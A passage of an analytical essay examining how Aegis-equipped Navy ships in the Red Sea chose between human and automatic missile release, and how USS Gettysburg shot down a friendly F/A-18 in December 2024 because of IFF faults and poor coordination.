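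Robertson's list of steps doesn't settle the matter either, because a doctrine statement can test whether a missile is inbound and within reach, just as an officer can by asking aloud. Ziezulewicz describes sailors who flag an inbound missile and approve firing orders. This fits human release, but it is a general description of the room, not evidence about any particular shot. Since Aegis crews usually require a person's approval before firing, human release is more likely for most of these engagements, especially those against drones. It is least certain for those against ballistic missiles.

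### Drones, dust and swapped tracks

A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen is easy to recognize by its speed and can only be hostile. Drones are harder to identify, the officer said, because they "just act like airplanes," which may belong to either side.

A former destroyer captain described how a ship could confuse a friendly jet with an enemy drone. He would first assume that an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying toward the carrier at 340 knots, was one of the carrier's own F/A-18s, and the ship's other systems would soon confirm this. But an enemy drone might appear at the same bearing and range, perhaps somewhat lower. The radar or the sailors can then swap the identities of the two tracks, so that the jet becomes a target and the drone appears safe.

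Crews guard against swaps with a drill they call "hook and look", in which an operator selects the track, checks what it is, and queries it again. The former captain said this was hard with two aircraft and "very, very hard" with fifteen aircraft, missiles and drones. A mistake can also spread, because someone on the Link 16 network can force an identity onto a track even if another ship has identified it differently.

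Some radar tracks don't correspond to a real object. Crews in the Red Sea regularly see what they call leaders, long lines on the radar that look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Under the invented Statement B from the earlier example, the ship fires at low, fast, unknown tracks within 15 nautical miles, so it would fire at a leader if the radar showed it low enough. A person can wait a moment for the line to disappear. A missile fired at a false track may also do harm. In Iraq, Patriot missiles fired at one hit Lieutenant White's jet.

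People also make the opposite mistake. "Sometimes you'll drop clutter so routinely that you could end up dropping a missile," the former captain said. Human release does not protect against this, and automatic release may not either if the crew has removed the track or adjusted the radar to ignore it.

The false tracks come largely from the air, which can bend radar waves enough to hide a target or make it seem to change direction. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* cites Johns Hopkins data from 20 live-fire exercises, in which the range at which the SPY-1 radar established a firm track varied by a factor of three to four. A firm track on a Mach 0.9 missile at 24 km leaves 78 seconds before impact, compared with 26 seconds at 8 km. According to the former captain, sand in the air makes radar tracking even harder in the Red Sea.

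The Navy had been slow to learn this. After missile attacks on its ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the center that develops its surface tactics acknowledged that its best understanding of such effects had come from simulations and exercises in easier conditions off Virginia and Southern California. Filipoff also criticizes the Navy for rarely fielding the small weather-measuring rockets it had tested by 2001.

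Conditions also change within a day. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that Robertson said Aegis performed differently in the mornings and the evenings. A crew that tests its weapons statements on arrival, with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red, therefore learns how they behave at that time of day. It would have to repeat the test at other hours to find out whether false tracks match the statements then.

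Because of these difficulties, different threats call for different settings. A ballistic missile descending on the ship is higher and faster than any friendly aircraft, and the crew has only seconds to respond. As with supersonic sea-skimmers, automatic release looks attractive under the break-even rule, as long as the radar seldom produces false tracks of that kind and no friendly jet is near the interceptor's path.

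Against drones, nearly every consideration favors manual engagement. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 12 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, so launching twenty seconds sooner gains very little. When Iranian drones attacked American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz on May 7, American Apaches were flying nearby, and an automatic engagement rule for slow, low tracks could have applied to the helicopters as well as the drones. A captain's best protection against shooting down an Apache was probably someone who knew where the Apaches were.

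But a drone's slow approach helps only if the crew uses the time. Hudner's crew had watched the drones circle for a while before one turned toward the ship, but still destroyed the last of them at a few hundred feet.

Subsonic cruise missiles fall between the two, since their low altitude and direction can help distinguish them from jets. A captain with no friendly aircraft in that direction might reasonably set them to Auto-Special, then switch them back to Auto SM before the carrier's jets return.

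### At most ninety missiles

A destroyer like Carney carries as many as 90 anti-aircraft missiles, according to Task & Purpose. The Navy has not published how many Carney fired at the 19 targets on October 19. Firing two at each, for example, would have used 38 missiles, or more than 40% of a full load, in ten hours. Fabian Hinz, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, points out that warships in the Red Sea were limited by the number of interceptors they could carry and the difficulty of replacing them.

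Robertson told reporters that his ship's magazine wasn't "endless". His crew found that some targets flew predictably enough to hit with the five-inch gun, so they saved missiles for harder ones. Using the gun this way requires someone to judge how dangerous the target is and let it come closer. This is often worth doing against a cheap drone, because the interceptor costs far more than the drone.

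Ballistic missile defense uses up ammunition faster. During the June 2025 fighting, three destroyers off Israel and two in the Red Sea fired 80 SM-3s, interceptors that hit ballistic missiles in space, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Naval News. Hudner alone fired at least 23 and had at least nine confirmed kills, roughly 2.6 missiles per confirmed kill.

The scarcity of interceptors is another reason to approve shots one at a time, apart from the risk to airliners and friendly jets. An officer who approves each shot can wait to see whether the first interceptor has hit before firing another. On Auto-Special, the ship would also fire missiles at false tracks unless the crew stopped it. A captain could limit the waste by writing a narrow rule, but no public account mentions one that depends on how many missiles are left.

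Cost is a weaker reason when a missile is about to hit the ship. The Naval News article on Gravely treats it as a concern for once the ship is safe. Cost also matters much more with drones than with anti-ship missiles, the targets against which captains would most want automatic release.

### What the Navy changed in 2024

The Navy began to study the engagements almost at once. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the Navy's tactics center for surface ships, said the center set up a round-the-clock watch to support crews after Carney's first battle (Eckstein 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*). For each engagement, ships and aircraft sent in their own accounts and the data recorded by their radars and combat systems. Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins and Lockheed Martin analyzed the data and told the ships what to change in their tactics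 or equipment settings. Robertson also said that Carney's sailors sent data ashore during the deployment and that experts helped them adjust Aegis to local conditions.

Lockheed and the Navy also sent small software updates to ships already deployed, rather than waiting for the next major version. Some of these updates helped crews counter drones. The Abraham Lincoln strike group tested changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East, and trained against attacks modeled on those in the Red Sea. Petersen and Spruance later went to war with the same group, though many of their sailors would have been replaced by then.

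Marks said the updates had brought "a significant increase in capability", but he was judging his own center's work and would not describe them, citing security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the updates improved the radar picture, the identification of tracks, or the doctrine statements. He thought existing tactics were sound and needed changes only "in the margins", so there is no sign that the Navy rethought when to use automatic release.

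The process was still faster than the Army's slow response to Patriot's known misclassifications before 2003. If the updates gave crews more accurate labels and fewer false tracks, they made both manual and automatic firing safer. They did not remove the danger to friendly aircraft, since USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets that December.

### How severe the raids were

The table shows the largest publicly described attacks and the closest calls. The entry for USS Laboon comes from Nieberg, who notes that carrier jets helped the destroyer.

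| Date | Ships | Weapons reported | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2023 | Carney | 15 drones, 4 land-attack cruise missiles | 10 hours | All 19 shot down |
| December 16, 2023 | Carney | 14 drones | Not given | All 14 shot down |
| December 26, 2023 | Laboon | 12 drones, 3 anti-ship ballistic missiles, 2 land-attack cruise missiles | 10 hours | All 17 shot down |
| January 30, 2024 | Gravely | 1 cruise missile | Not given | Destroyed within a mile |
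| June 15, 2025 | Thomas Hudner | 2 attacking drones | Not given | Destroyed within a mile |
| May 7, 2026 | Truxtun, Mason, Rafael Peralta | Missiles, drones and boats, no count | Several hours | No hits |
| Early September 2026 | A carrier and a destroyer | Ballistic missiles, no count | Not given | No hits, according to CENTCOM |

If the crews mostly kept human release, it was good enough for every attack listed here, including ballistic missiles that gave the crew 20 seconds or less. That is evidence in its favor. But most of the intercepts in the first months involved one or two targets at a time, and van Tol thought the Houthis' weapons had not been very advanced. Crews also had weeks to learn what Robertson called the "pattern of life" of the attacks, and a ship that faces a large salvo on the first day of a war would not have that time.

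Carney's own record shows how little a run of successes can rule out. Suppose that its 51 engagements were equal and independent tests, each with one weapon that could have hit the ship. With no hits in 51 tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/51) ≈ 5.7%

At a 5.7% failure rate, the chance that at least one of eight missiles gets through is about 37%, even if eight arriving together are no harder to stop than eight arriving one after another. The earlier saturation example suggests they would be much harder. The true failure rate may be far below 5.7%, but many of the 51 engagements were against weapons aimed at merchant ships, so they tested the ship's self-defense less severely than the calculation assumes.

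The former destroyer captain who spoke to Ziezulewicz called it "lucky" that no ship had been hit in the Red Sea, and thought that a crashed radar or a badly aligned Phalanx could be enough to let a missile through. Such failures would hurt a ship whether it was engaging automatically or manually. The attacks in the Strait of Hormuz may have been a harder test of human approval, but the published accounts don't include how many missiles arrived in the same minute, which largely determines whether one officer could have approved each shot.

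## USS Gettysburg, 2024: two missiles fired at friendly jets

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the fighters for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The first SM-2 destroyed one jet seconds after its two aviators ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

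The Navy released its investigation on December 4, 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The full report is 152 pages long, but Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes it as the most heavily redacted of four accident reports the Navy published that day.

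### Six hours of defense, then two shots

Gettysburg was the strike group's air defense commander, responsible for protecting the ships against aircraft and missiles. A commander aboard Truman controlled the fighters, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier, and on December 21 it launched its first strike on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

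The table follows Shukla's timeline, in Greenwich time, with details from Marine Corps Times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:49 p.m. | Fighters take off to defend the ships |
| 6:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, which returns just after 9:00 |
| 6:17 | The strike jets take off |
| 6:21 | The carrier's radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 8:03 | The strike jets have released their weapons and turn back; the radar plane tracks eight more threats, and commanders reassign some strike jets and tankers to defense |
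| 9:09 | Two warships each fire an SM-2 at an incoming missile |
| 9:51 | All the strike jets are back on the carrier, but two fighter patrols, the tankers and the radar plane are still flying |
| 11:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 11:24 to 11:26 | Gettysburg announces by radio that it is engaging, then fires two missiles about 40 seconds apart |
| About 11:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still given no order to stop |

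Shukla puts the first launch at 11:24, while Marine Corps Times puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26.

The first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew saw the launch and assumed that Gettysburg was firing at a drone they had been looking for. They ejected when the missile turned toward them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, at about 5,000 feet. Its crew saw the explosion and the second launch, and the pilot switched on the afterburners. The second missile passed the jet about five seconds after its motor burned out.

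On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 11:25 that a supposed cruise missile now had friendly markings on the display. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group worked by command by negation, so the battle watch captain, the officer on watch for the admiral, could have canceled the engagement. Investigators found that this officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

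An order could have prevented the second launch only if it had reached Gettysburg within about 40 seconds of the first, early in the five-minute delay. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation still found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The ship remained free to fire at the third aircraft for the rest of the delay. Even an order might not have been enough. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

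None of the published accounts mentions an attempt to abort either missile in flight, as the sailors at Dahlgren had done.

### How the jets lost their friendly labels

An F/A-18 answers an encrypted IFF query, now called Mode 5, and also sends its identity and position over Link 16. Either signal should have been enough to identify the jet as friendly.

Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. It sometimes displayed old replies, failed to display Mode 5 replies at all, or failed to match them to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability. Shukla counts an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the equipment failed and the crew reset it five times. They did not report this to the strike group, although the group's standing orders called for fully working IFF.

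Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, traced much of the trouble to software. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Eyer wrote that Command and Decision was holding up Mode 5 replies, position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators. The Navy had delivered the program with these faults and had not told the ship about them. Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its investigation, and relied on unnamed sources. But at the release, an officer briefing reporters confirmed that the IFF problem needed a software fix and was not limited to cruisers, which makes this part of Eyer's account fairly credible.

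The datalinks were also unreliable. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days but was working by the time of the shots. Eyer says the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which could have identified the jets independently, was down and that the ship had not reported this.

Just before the engagement, the crew had also reduced the radar's coverage to protect a helicopter coming in to land on Gettysburg from the beam. Coverage returned only shortly before the shots. By Eyer's account, one operator had earlier received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody identified it as a "vampire", an incoming missile. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar, so its crew was less able to correct the mistake.

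The launches also endangered the helicopter. Shukla writes that it was still approaching when Gettysburg fired the first missile and that the flash blinded the crew's night-vision goggles. Nobody had warned the crew. Gettysburg fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

### "Expectation and false belief"

The operators on watch did not know that IFF was failing. The investigation describes an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The failure changed how the operators should have interpreted a missing reply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can illustrate this.

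Suppose a crew thinks an approaching track is ten times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile. A missile never answers IFF. If a friendly jet fails to answer only 1% of the time, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, so the odds become:

(1/10) × (1/0.01) = 10 to 1 that it is a missile

If the equipment loses half of all friendly replies, the same silence means much less:

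(1/10) × (1/0.5) = 1 to 5, or about a 17% chance that it is a missile

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why five unreported resets mattered. A crew that didn't know about the resets could trust the equipment and feel almost certain, when it had reason to look for other evidence.

Gettysburg's observers also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The mistake was understandable, since the strike jets had all landed by 9:51, but the fighter patrols and tankers were still in the air. To anyone who held that belief, a returning jet would have seemed hardly possible, rather than ten times as likely as a missile, so even a crew that distrusted its IFF might have fired.

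The crew had poor information for keeping track of friendly aircraft. Aviators who attended the rehearsal meeting for the strike could not recall anyone representing the air defense commander. Gettysburg had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. When commanders moved more jets to defense that evening, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors. As aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. The crew labeled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly" before mistaking them for missiles.

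More practice together might have exposed these gaps earlier. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shots. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was with the group for 23% of the days the carrier's aircraft flew. One strike group official told investigators that earlier training had moved from one item to the next without time to repeat what had not worked.

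Eyer says the force was under "Air Warning Red", in which ships were expected to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Such an order protects a carrier from unidentified missiles, but it also exposes friendly aircraft to fire when IFF fails. Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended, and says the investigation considered fatigue a possible factor.

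### Whether the captain could have known

The investigators judged Hodges's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, and that his team could not help him improve it. But they found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots.

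Fogarty had been more lenient toward Captain Rogers of Vincennes, finding that he acted prudently on the information he had. The findings differ partly because Rogers's investigators credited him for relying on what his crew told him, while the Gettysburg investigators also considered what the captain and his team could have found out. That included the state of the ship's IFF, which the sailors who reset it knew about even if the watch team did not.

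The track's speed may have offered another clue. The first jet was flying at 300 knots, half the speed of the Silkworm that HMS Gloucester shot down in 1991. But Houthi cruise missiles may be slower than a Silkworm, and no published account gives the speed or height shown on Gettysburg's consoles, so it is hard to say how obvious the discrepancy was.

Some people apparently recognized the aircraft. Eyer writes that an electronic warfare operator on the cruiser identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and Command and Decision held up the message. Someone on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough to get through. If Eyer's sources are right, a louder warning might have saved the aircraft. But the crew would have had to pick it out from other voices during an attack, and on Vincennes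 the loudest reports were wrong.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Navy has not published the punishments. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said only that they ranged from making a sailor requalify for a watch position to procedures under military law. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed, by not assessing the combined effect of the group's equipment problems and lack of practice.

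### Signs that people approved the shots

None of the published accounts of the investigation names the engagement setting or mentions an active doctrine statement. The Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions, so it may have blacked out that information too.

The evidence suggests that the crew fired the missiles manually. Shukla names the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer responsible for anti-air warfare as involved in the engagement. Before the first launch, the ship announced that it was "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning missiles. The crew targeted the third aircraft without firing. Most importantly, the investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision and asked whether it was reasonable. If the computer had fired by itself, they would presumably also have had to examine a decision to activate Auto-Special, though a redaction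 could hide that examination.

The 40 seconds between the launches are weak evidence of whether the second engagement was manual or automatic. A crew could have carried it out by hand in that time, since the sailors at Dahlgren took well under a minute. But an automatic rule with a range limit could have produced a similar gap, because a jet flying five nautical miles behind another at the same 300 knots crosses that limit 60 seconds later.

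### What the other settings would have done

Aegis has one safeguard that should work on every setting. Eyer says that the system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot and blocks the launch if the target gives a valid friendly reply. This check did not block either launch that night. If Command and Decision was holding up the replies, as Eyer believes, the fault both misled the crew and disabled the check, and it would have disabled the check under automatic release too.

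The result would probably have been much the same on manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM. The crew already believed the jets were missiles, so there is little reason to expect that it would have approved a shot on one setting and refused it on another. Manual would have required more work from the crew, though, and the extra seconds might have allowed a warning to get through before the second launch.

On Auto-Special, whether Aegis fired on the jets would have depended on the rule in use. Under Statement B, the invented rule for cruise missiles, it would not have fired at that point, whatever labels the jets had, because they were above the 1,000-foot limit. The first jet was also too slow to match the rule. As with Flight 655 in 1988, people chose to fire on aircraft that a narrow automatic rule would have excluded.

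But a captain in the Red Sea might well have wanted a broader rule, because Houthi drones are slower than cruise missiles and a weapon can approach from higher than 1,000 feet. Suppose the rule covered unknown tracks below 6,000 feet and faster than 250 knots. Both jets would have met it if they were close enough and the second was flying as fast as the first. The ship would then have fired at them automatically, and perhaps at the third aircraft too. If all three matched, the broad rule would have caused three wrong shots, compared with two under human release and none under Statement B.

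Excluding any track with a friendly IFF reply from automatic engagement would have failed for the same reason as the built-in check. Excluding the lane along which jets approach the carrier would have worked better, because it relies on the position measured by radar instead of a reply. However, it would also have left a gap in the automatic defense leading straight to the carrier.

Testing the rules with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red might have exposed the problem. If the crew had activated the broad rule while the carrier's jets were landing, Command and Decision would have tried to engage any jet whose friendly label had disappeared. But Gettysburg had been with the carrier in the Red Sea for only three days, and an intermittent fault might not have appeared during the test.

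### The Navy's record after Vincennes

Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like Vincennes had happened in nearly thirty years. No counterexample was known then, and the record lasted until the Gettysburg shootdown in 2024. In American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025), Steven Wills named Vincennes as the last accidental shootdown before Gettysburg.

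Most of those 36 years were peaceful, so the number of wrong shots per engagement is a better measure than the number of years between them. Gettysburg fired at the friendly jets only about 14 months after Carney's first battle, which supports Scharre's doubt that a peacetime record would carry over to war.

Aegis's friendly-fire record still compares favorably with Patriot's in 2003. By the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. One publicly known episode in 200 attacks is a rate of 0.5%, whereas 18% of American Patriot engagements were friendly fire. The two rates count different things, since an attack may involve several weapons or none that the ships shoot at, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The problem also occurs on ships without Aegis. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper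 drone and missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Gettysburg incident also fits Scharre's view that Aegis had been safe because its crews practiced constantly. This crew had spent little time among the aircraft it was supposed to protect. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, having just finished a modernization that took years, but new equipment could not replace that experience. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also faulted people for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Hawley had found a similar problem in Patriot crews.

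### Software fixes, retraining and a search for AI

When the report was released, the Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, part of it on the IFF fault. The officers said they were "on a path" to clearing the software problems across the fleet, so the work was not complete in December 2025. They did not say which ships had the corrected software.

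Repairing the IFF software helps on every setting, because people, doctrine statements and the automatic check before launch all use IFF replies. It is probably the most valuable of the known remedies, but it doesn't address a crew's failure to notice the next fault. For that, the ship would need a clear warning on the tactical action officer's display when IFF stops working, or a crew that reliably reports the failure. The strike group's standing orders already required working IFF, yet five resets in five hours went unreported.

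The Navy's tactics center for surface ships is leading 15 training initiatives. Their details are not public, but the findings suggest they should cover keeping count of returning aircraft, working with degraded IFF, and interrupting a captain who is about to make a mistake. Shukla writes that the strike group sharply reduced flying and tightened its air defense procedures after the shootdown. This presumably made another mistake like it less likely but somewhat restricted the group's operations.

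*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a project by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats, and it asked companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026. One stated difficulty is distinguishing objects that are close together. Solving that problem could eventually help a ship keep two tracks separate, but the project is not a fix for Aegis or its IFF.

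Similar software on a warship might have flagged Gettysburg's label as doubtful by comparing the jets' speed and descent with a normal carrier landing. To identify them as friendly with confidence, it would also have needed their last confirmed positions and a correct list of the aircraft still in the air. The ship's faulty datalinks made the positions unreliable, and its crew thought no aircraft were still in the air.
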